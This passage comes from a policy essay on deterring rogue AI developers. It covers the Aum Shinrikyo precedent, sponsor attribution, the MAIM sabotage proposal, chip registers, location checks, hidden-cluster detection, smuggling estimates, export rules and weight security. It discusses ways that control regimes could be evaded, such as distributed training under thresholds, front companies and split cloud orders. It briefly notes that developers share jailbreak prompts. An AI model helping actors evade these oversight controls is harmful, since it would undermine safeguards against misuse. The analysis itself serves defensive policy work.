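The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the closest real case to the invented sect. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, several trained scientists in its leadership, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

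The cult did have something to lose at first. When a follower drowned by accident in 1988, its leaders were seeking recognition as a religious body, which brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had them burn the body in secret. When a friend of the dead man later tried to leave, they killed him, according to the expanded Japanese edition of the study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *オウム真理教* (2012). Fear of the authorities led the cult to hide its actions rather than restrain them.

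In November 1989, cult members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and baby son. A few days later, an aide read the killers the law covering such acts, which carried the death penalty. The reading was presumably meant to keep them loyal. None of them could now leave safely, so the death penalty had become a reason to stay. In terms of the rule, *q* had risen almost to *p*, and further crimes added little to the punishment they already faced.

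The police still had a large effect, partly by accident. In autumn 1990, they arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. Aum also avoided ordinary suppliers of bacteria, apparently because an order might be traceable, and it probably never obtained a strain that could have hurt anyone.

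Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not be an effective deterrent but can do a lot to prevent weapons development. They call the police "remarkably lax" in their handling of Aum (quoted in Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011), yet occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times. These delays mattered because, according to one of the cult's scientists who spoke to the researchers, Aum would have reached mass production of sarin within a few more years.

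Bleek thinks that long periods without consequences emboldened the cult, and argues for firm responses to smaller offences before a group moves on to larger ones. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul-smelling mist from one of the cult's buildings, and police took samples that nobody tested until 1995. After members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, investigators at first suspected a local resident.

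By March 1995, the police had connected Aum to chemical weapons. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, reports that they planned a major raid for March 22. Asahara learned that a raid was likely and on March 18 ordered his followers to prepare sarin, probably to create chaos and prevent the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. His followers attacked the Tokyo subway on March 20. With the raid approaching, Asahara no longer had any reason to hold back. A government that has found a dangerous group should therefore avoid giving it days of warning.

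Japan hanged Asahara and six other members of Aum Shinrikyo in July 2018, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018). The penalty could hardly have been harsher, so a better chance of being caught in 1990 or 1993 would have done more to deter the group than a more severe punishment.

This is a single, unusual case. The biological programme failed largely through incompetence, and it might have failed without police interference. An AI model is also easier to hide than a weapons programme, which favours the attacker. Aum was vulnerable to the mere rumour of a raid because it had buildings full of incriminating equipment, and it lost many months taking them apart. Somebody who has a model on a hard drive can hide it in an afternoon. However, a sect that wanted to use the model to make a pathogen would still need a laboratory, and the fear of a raid would disrupt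 that work as much as it disrupted Aum's.

### Threatening the sponsor

States are easier to threaten than sects because they have territory that others can retaliate against, and their leaders usually want to stay alive and in power. Lieber and Press (2013) rely on this in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* to argue that no government would secretly hand a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group. Such a government would have to expect that nobody could trace the attack, but past attacks suggest that investigators could. The Belfer Center's summary of the same research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reports that investigators traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks. Lieber and Press put the figure at 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

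Once investigators identified the group, they could identify its sponsor. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and by Lieber and Press's account only one sponsor, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material for them. Some doubt would remain, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* reports their reply that a country in Israel's position would not wait for complete proof if Hezbollah bombed it and it suspected Iran.

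An AI system used in an attack would leave worse evidence than a nuclear weapon. Investigators who obtained a copy might recognise the model it came from, but they would learn who developed it and little about how the attackers got it. They could trace an open-weight model only as far as a public download page, and a stolen one to the victim of the theft. A nuclear weapon's origin is informative because few governments have such weapons and they guard them closely, whereas anyone can copy model weights perfectly.

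The 97% figure also comes from attacks with bombs and guns, in which the attackers often die at the scene or claim responsibility. Biological attacks can take much longer to solve. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a government scientist who killed himself before he could be charged. Cyberattackers can also frame another country, a danger that led Chan to propose a hotline.

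A large training project leaves more evidence. A malicious company running one would have many suppliers and employees, and one of them would probably talk after a disaster, so a state that hosted the company would be taking a real risk of exposure. The risk would be much smaller for a state that quietly gave a group some money, a few servers and an adapted open-weight model.

Poor evidence of who sponsored an attack weakens the threat of punishment mostly by making it hard to believe. In theory, a very severe threat can make up for a low chance of attribution. If a government would gain 10 units of value from secretly helping attackers and would lose 1,000 if it fell from power, even a 5% chance of that loss should deter it. But a victim is unlikely to overthrow a government on a 5% suspicion, and the sponsor knows this.

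A state can also be responsible without deliberately helping. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, distinguishes a transfer that the government authorised from one that results from a security breach. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the United States has said it would hold states "fully accountable" for helping terrorists to get nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*. Extending this to a merely negligent state, such as one with badly guarded weapons, is much more controversial. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) warned that nuclear terrorism would remain a danger even if Lieber and Press were right about deliberate transfers.

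Negligence is probably the more common problem with AI. If thieves take a frontier model from an American laboratory and somebody uses it to attack India, it's hard to imagine India retaliating against the United States. Fines and liability for careless developers are more believable threats, and give them a reason to improve their security before anything happens.

North Korea shows that attribution alone is also not enough to deter. Other governments have publicly blamed it for its thefts for years, but it has kept stealing. Threats of isolation work best on countries that are not yet isolated, and North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that more would do it little further harm. Its nuclear weapons also make attacking it very dangerous.

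### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed threat between the great powers is sabotage. In their 2025 strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states are already approaching what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

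Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have good reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate other states, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Other states could stop the project by means ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this, they argue, will not make the attempt. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, place large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

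By Snyder's definition, the sabotage is denial more than punishment, because it takes away what the state was trying to get. It therefore raises *p* and *c*, while *L* comes from the risk of a wider conflict.

Terrorists don't fit this arrangement, so Hendrycks and colleagues leave them to nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, weights and dangerous abilities out of their hands. A superpower has large data centres that a rival can find and damage, cities and an economy to protect, and ordinary AI work that it can continue if it holds back. The sect has none of these. If it has a copy of a dangerous model, wrecking one server achieves nothing as long as another copy exists.

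Even between superpowers, the scheme has drawn a lot of criticism. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists four main problems raised by critics at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS): rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got, nobody has defined which step would justify sabotage, sabotage could lead to war, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading.

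The last of these is the most basic. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), describes the sabotage as preventive. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, and a country can avoid it by not attacking. Preventive sabotage has to happen before a rival succeeds, based on a guess about what the rival is close to achieving. A state that guesses wrong may wait too long or attack a project that was no threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overtake them.

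Deterrence then depends on how well states can watch each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. A better training method might leave no outward sign. Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, also doubts that deterrence through sabotage would work (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*).

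Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would be likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Supporters also see the standoff as a foundation for agreements and verification. The reply has some force against the charge that MAIM invites conflict, because states would fear a rival's superintelligence even if no one had proposed MAIM. It is less convincing on whether states could observe a rival's progress. Spies can probably learn a good deal about a project with thousands of employees, but they would find it harder to tell that it is six weeks from success than to discover that it exists.

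### Sabotaging a hidden project

The malicious company has less protection than a superpower, and the government that tolerates it may not care about it very much. Other states could therefore begin by threatening the host. If the company's taxes, bribes and prestige are worth 10 to the government, and sanctions would cost it 50, it should close the company as soon as it thinks sanctions are more than 20% likely, provided it believes that closing the company would prevent them. Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to be able to deter sponsors from supporting large attacks even where they can't deter support for small ones, because the response would grow with the damage.

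Such threats sometimes fail. In 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban government of Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban refused even though an invasion was clearly coming. A host state may share the beliefs of the group it shelters, doubt the threat, or be too weak to comply.

If the host refuses, sabotage could still delay the project. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before its discovery in 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching. Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger programme in secret.

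An AI project could recover more easily in one respect, because developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run. A company that lost its data centre could resume from the last copy once it found other chips, though finding them might be hard. If the company had spent its whole $1 billion on 32,000 chips, their destruction would probably ruin it. If it had rented them, most of the loss would fall on the owner, who might be an innocent business in a third country.

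Quietly spoiling the training run might work better than destroying the hardware, because the company could waste months before noticing that its model wasn't improving properly. Either way, the saboteurs would have to act during the run, which lasts about three months. Once the run is over and the company has copied the weights elsewhere, bombing the data centre would not destroy the model.

Acting that quickly means acting on incomplete information. Suppose a malicious company owns one of a thousand data centres of a suitable size, and intelligence agencies have a method that flags the guilty one 90% of the time and each innocent one 5% of the time. They would get about 50 false alarms, and any flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the right one. That would justify a closer look, but no sensible government would bomb a foreign company because of it. A superpower's main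 AI project is much easier to identify, which is one reason the MAIM argument doesn't transfer well to small hidden projects.

Sabotage also becomes less useful as projects get smaller. A company that adapts an open-weight model doesn't need a 32,000-chip data centre, and it can replace the few machines it does need within days. Attacking those machines would carry nearly the same diplomatic risk as attacking a large site, but would cause a much shorter delay. If the host state has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, the risk may be too great to justify any delay that sabotage could cause.

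Force is therefore most plausible against a large, expensive training project in a weak state, when several intelligence agencies have confidently identified the site. Governments that know this much can often try something less dangerous first, such as persuading the chip supplier to stop its next shipment.

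## Denying chips and computing power

Refusing to sell someone chips is easier than sabotaging a data centre, and it works on people who don't fear punishment. Like the case for coordination, it assumes that only a few companies and states hold the inputs for a dangerous AI system and that somebody will find a hidden project in time. Both assumptions are most plausible when an actor has to train its own model, because training takes so many chips.

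### Why governments focus on chips

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled staff, but these are hard to withhold. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and an engineer can take what she knows to another country. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with a serial number, and only one group can use it at a time.

Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In a reply to critics, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, points out that nearly all of the specialized memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and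 Micron. China has been trying to reproduce this supply chain and is making slow progress, and a terrorist group would have no chance of doing so.

Governments could search for secret data centres instead of tracking chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect this to be less reliable, because a covert site may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at making many small sites work as one. They would use both methods but rely mainly on tracking chips.

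The main drawback of restricting AI chips is that they are ordinary commercial goods. Almost everyone who buys weapons-grade uranium is building a weapon or a reactor, but a thousand AI chips most likely belong to a normal business. A control system therefore has to find out who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

### Licences and a register

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no government has adopted, shows what a complete system might look like. It is meant to stop anyone, including the great powers, from building superintelligence, so it is stricter than a system aimed only at rogue actors would need to be. A rogue developer would still face all of its restrictions.

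Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from production through sale to installation, and a plant that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally sell the chips to each other, but normally not to anyone outside the agreement. The rules for chip-making machines would be tighter, with even a sale between members needing the consent of both the United States and China. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that gets the machines can go on making chips after it leaves the agreement.

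The official who grants an export licence sees the buyer's name and stated purpose, but the buyer may be a front company that plans to resell the chips. The draft therefore adds a register. Within 120 days, each member would have to list every cluster above a small size, with its location, the type and number of its chips, and serial numbers where available. Members would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner could not report a chip as scrap and then sell it.

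The register lets inspectors check one set of records against another. If a manufacturer has sold 50,000 chips to a country and its register shows 45,000, somebody has to explain the other 5,000. But even a very good register can miss a dangerous number of chips. If the world had ten million AI chips and the register covered 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing, about three times as many as the malicious company could buy with its whole $1 billion. Scher and colleagues make the same point against plans that would track only new chips, arguing that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

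### Checking locations and customers

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, or the chips could report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known locations send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive faster than light allows.

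The chip signs its replies with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. The weaker versions might be enough against a group such as a sect, which has fewer chip specialists than a national intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues think location tracking through software updates would be particularly effective against non-state actors. Owners can refuse an update, but fewer would if it included essential security fixes.

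Location checks don't help when a customer rents chips through the cloud, because the chips stay in their approved location. A cloud company can ask who a customer is, who owns it and how it plans to use the chips, much as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs.

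Such checks would probably catch a known criminal or a shell company with no history. The malicious company would pass them, because it is a real company and can show a plausible business plan. A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that no single order looks unusually large. Cloud companies would have to share information about orders to notice this, but they are competitors and don't like to discuss their customers.

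### What 16 chips can do

The draft has to leave some chips unmonitored, or inspectors would be visiting universities and hobbyists. It sets the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed it. So would the same number of chips in different places if they worked together on a single task.

How much training 16 H100s can do depends on the numerical precision used. At 16-bit precision and 40% of top speed, as in the earlier cost estimates, they perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for supervision, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, its threshold for the ban.

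Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient developer, who runs the chips at 50% of their top speed and uses 8-bit arithmetic. This arithmetic is less precise but twice as fast. The same 16 chips then reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the two calculations are consistent. A control system should be designed around the faster figures because it has to work against competent people.

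Scher and colleagues conclude that a group with unregistered chips could reach the supervised range but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the banned range. That seems right for a group that obeys the 16-chip limit, because few developers would spend two years on a model weaker than ones they could have downloaded at the start.

The limit is less effective against someone who adapts an existing model. The 16 unmonitored chips are too few to train a frontier model but enough to alter and use a very capable one. The draft separately bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, but 16 chips could pass that level in about ten weeks at the faster rate or six months at the slower one, and most adaptation takes far less computing. Sixteen H100s also have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight.

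Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and expect many of these to have public weights. The limit could be lowered, possibly to eight H100s, but each reduction would add many more sites to search for.

### Inspecting declared sites

Any cluster of more than 16 chips would have to be in a declared data centre, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code for review and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

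Dishonest operators would not declare a banned training run. To catch them, Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring operators to show that their chips were too busy with other work to have trained a banned model. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the faster rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000, so to rule one out the operator would have to account for the other 439,000, or 61% of the total. If the run could have been spread over a year, the operator would have to account for almost 97%. Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the declared work, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted, and nobody has built one.

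A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The group could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical ideas in their survey.

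A state that suspects an undeclared site in another could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. A company could erase a lot of evidence in a day, but it would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed.

The politics are less promising because the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could block one to protect a company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) acknowledges that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a similar right to short-notice inspections since 1997 and have never used it.

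### Finding hidden sites

A rogue developer won't declare its chips, and if it is in a non-member state, inspectors can't visit. Intelligence agencies and the police then have to find it, and their chances depend heavily on the size of its cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could train a model and how soon after an agreement starts governments should have found them. The power figures below are their 700 watts per H100 multiplied by the number of chips, and exclude cooling.

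| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

A site with 10,000 or more chips usually has a large building, an electrical substation and a lot of waste heat, all of which satellites can see. Somebody could hide one inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to confirm that they are still producing aluminium. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible.

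Electricity use is little help in finding smaller sites, because the chips in a 16-chip cluster draw only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At these sizes, investigators would depend on sales records, interviews with the technicians who install cooling and servers, and undercover officers posing as chip dealers. Undercover work is well suited to catching criminals and sects, who have to buy from strangers, but is of little use against a foreign government's secret project.

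People inside a project may be the best source of information about it. Scher recommends rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would also offer informants and their families asylum. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 95% with 150 staff, 55% with 40 and 10% with five. The sect's members would probably be less willing to talk than ordinary employees, so its chance of exposure could be even lower.

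The targets in the last column are also tight. Governments would be finding 1,000-chip clusters on day 10, but a cluster that started on day 1 could finish a 10²⁴ run on day 12. At the slower rate, with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take 29 days, which gives investigators a better chance. The targets are goals for a well-prepared coalition and have not been tested in practice.

### How many chips leak

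The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results give some idea of how well such controls work in practice. In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues put the total at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s by late 2025, but cite no source. Both ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled goods directly.

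Even the middle estimate for a single year would be more than four times the 32,000 chips that the malicious company could afford, and nearly 90 times the 1,600 that the sect would need for a three-month run of the smaller model priced earlier.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. These cases show that investigators can trace large shipments after the fact, but they also suggest that a smuggler can move thousands of chips before anyone intervenes.

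Most smuggled chips presumably go to Chinese AI companies with ordinary commercial plans. A sect couldn't easily buy them, since it would have to find dealers, pay more than the normal price and risk buying from an undercover officer. But the dealers already break the law for money, and they can't reliably learn what a customer intends.

The system also relies on the company that sells the chips. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was stepping down amid a scandal over chips and China. BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026) traces the scandal. He was back in charge by 23 November, according to Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026). The accusations come from press reports rather than a court. But if a manufacturer did ignore violations, the licences and sales records would be less reliable than they seem.

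### The remote-access rule

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import the best American chips could rent them in a third country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

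The rule still controls exports, so it applies to the chips and not directly to renting out their computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it targets data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into one of these data centres. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later switched to such customers. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

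"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which should stop an operator from dividing a big customer's work among its own buildings.

This threshold is fairly low for keeping China's largest developers from using American chips, but high compared with the draft treaty's limit of 16. A customer with 758 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days and one the size of gpt-oss-120B's in a little over six months.

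A bigger limitation for deterring rogue actors is that the rule sorts customers by nationality. It would apply to a malicious company headquartered in North Korea but not to a Japanese sect or a front company in most of Europe, whatever they wanted the chips for. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempted many sales to companies headquartered in the US.

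American policy has also been unsteady. The Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules in January 2025, the Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce them, and the November rule formally withdrew most of them. Each change means that smugglers and honest exporters have to learn new rules. More importantly, these controls treat China as the adversary, while the draft treaty relies on China to inspect its own data centres and track the chips its factories make.

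### Smaller sites, better methods and other chips

Training a model across many small sites is the most direct challenge to the draft's 16-chip limit. In 2024, the US company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers across three continents. Each server had eight H100s, so none would have exceeded the limit on its own. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which supervision would begin.

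One 16-chip site performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at the slower rate. If spreading the work across sites caused no loss of efficiency, five sites could reach the banned level in a year, and 25 could match the computing power used to train gpt-oss-120B. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 500 sites. In practice some efficiency would be lost, and INTELLECT-1 was a small model, so these estimates err in the rogue developer's favour.

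The draft addresses distributed training by treating linked chips as a single cluster and banning research on training methods that would escape monitoring, but neither rule helps locate violators. Tracking chips, which Scher and Thiergart prefer, is a better answer because a developer has to get its chips from somewhere, however widely it scatters them. A working register could reveal that 8,000 chips are missing, whether they are in one building or 500, but it might well miss a shortfall of only 400. Distributed training therefore weakens controls on smaller models a lot and controls on the largest models rather less.

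Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so any fixed threshold weakens over time. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting the research itself, which would be much harder to police than chips. Scher reports that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments with less than eight H100s' worth of computing, a scale he calls "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones matter. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That might slow the field considerably, but the methods already published would remain available, and they are enough for a rogue developer who only wants to repeat what others have done.

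Older chips are less of a problem. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, is about a third as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so replacing 1,600 H100s takes roughly 5,000 A100s. Those would draw nearly twice as much power and need more space, cables and people, all of which makes a project easier to find. The draft's limit applies to total computing power, so it covers a large number of old chips as well as a small number of new ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that chips wear out and go out of date, so a country that can't buy replacements will have fewer useful ones each year. But this happens too slowly to affect a group that needs its chips for only three months.

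Chip makers outside the agreement remain a possible source. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce the best chips. This is convincing because those countries contain nearly the whole supply chain. If China stayed out, its manufacturers could supply whomever its government allowed, and Scher and colleagues already count some of their AI chips as notable. A non-member might not want to supply a terrorist group, but a respectable-looking company could probably buy chips there without anyone intending harm.

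### What each actor would face

Chip controls would hardly hinder the ransomware gang, which can run and adapt a downloaded model on hardware that even the strict draft treaty would not monitor. At worst, the gang might have to buy chips instead of renting them.

To train the smaller model under the rules in force in late 2026, the sect might rent 1,600 chips through a front company and succeed unless the cloud provider became suspicious. Under the draft treaty, it would have to collect chips outside the system and run them in secret. About 400 H100s could train the model in a year. At 2025 prices they would cost $12.5 million, which the sect could afford even if smugglers charged several times as much. It would be harder to buy that many from strangers without attracting the police and then run them for a year unnoticed. The treaty would probably prevent the sect from training the model.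 But the sect could then download a model of about the same size, so the benefit to everyone else would be small unless public models were much less dangerous than the one it planned to build.

The malicious company has the most to lose. If its host state joined the agreement and enforced it, the company couldn't do the 10²⁶ run that only it can afford. If the host stayed out, the company would have to smuggle in up to 32,000 chips. That many chips would draw 22 megawatts before cooling, giving intelligence agencies a good chance of finding them in time to act, by sabotage if necessary. If smugglers charged double, the company's entire fortune would buy only 16,000 chips, and the run would take six months instead of three.

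Existing controls give much weaker protection. They would obstruct a company based in an embargoed country, but one based elsewhere could probably buy its chips legally unless somebody already suspected it. Even the full treaty would be less certain to catch the company if it settled for the smaller model. That run's 1,600 chips would draw only about a megawatt, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure a search would find a cluster that small.

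## Denying capable models: cooperation among developers

Chip controls barely affect a ransomware gang that downloads a model or pays for an account, so the companies that train capable models have to deny it access themselves. They can guard their weights against theft, leave dangerous abilities out of the models they publish, check who their customers are, and warn one another about customers they ban. The second premise of the case for coordination is that developers can agree to take such measures. Some American developers already cooperate this way, but a criminal they all turn away can still download a Chinese model that is a few months behind theirs.

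### Guarding the weights

In 2024, researchers at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and many disloyal employees, and the fifth the most determined operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought the fifth level was not yet achievable.

The third level would be enough against most rogue actors, since the gang is a criminal syndicate and the sect's best chance is to get a believer hired by the developer. The malicious company is harder to stop if spies from its host state help it, because the developer must then defend against a government.

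Developers can take some simple measures against theft, such as letting very few employees copy the weights, requiring a second person to approve each copy, and limiting how fast data leaves their servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up a terabyte. A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to copy it. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft takes 116 days, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Customers receive mostly text, so a limit on each server needn't slow the service much.

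One developer's security also affects everyone else, since a thief can choose the easiest target. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends largely on the least careful participant. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing from each of the four careful ones, and a 10% chance of stealing from the fifth. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 17%. If the careful four halve their own risk, the overall chance falls to 13.5%. If they instead help the fifth match their present standard, it falls to 9.6%.

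Good security practices are easy to share and reveal little about how a model works, so rivals should be able to help each other with security. But an American company would find it awkward to help a Chinese one when the US government treats China as the adversary in its chip rules.

### Bans and shared warnings

A company with perfectly secure model weights can still have a criminal as a customer. It can close his account, but he can open one with another company.

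Suppose six companies host equally capable models, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a malicious customer before he does any damage. If the companies never share information, he can try them one after another, and he fails only if all six notice him, a 1.6% chance. If a ban by one company applies at all six, he fails if the first company he tries notices him, so his chance of failing rises to 50% even though no company has become better at detection.

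The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, also has six member companies. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed them in testimony to the US Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes. These are weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

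According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, information about threats can include details of possible attackers, and members have exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and whole collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. Sharing these prompts is useful because one that works on one company's model often works on others. These exchanges still fall short of a common list of banned customers. The agreement is also voluntary, so a company can withhold an embarrassing case.

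The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism that mixes them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). That seems sensible, since a company will probably warn a competitor about a new trick more readily if doing so doesn't also mean admitting a failure to a regulator. But a government that wants to know how often criminals misuse AI can't rely on a private exchange between companies.

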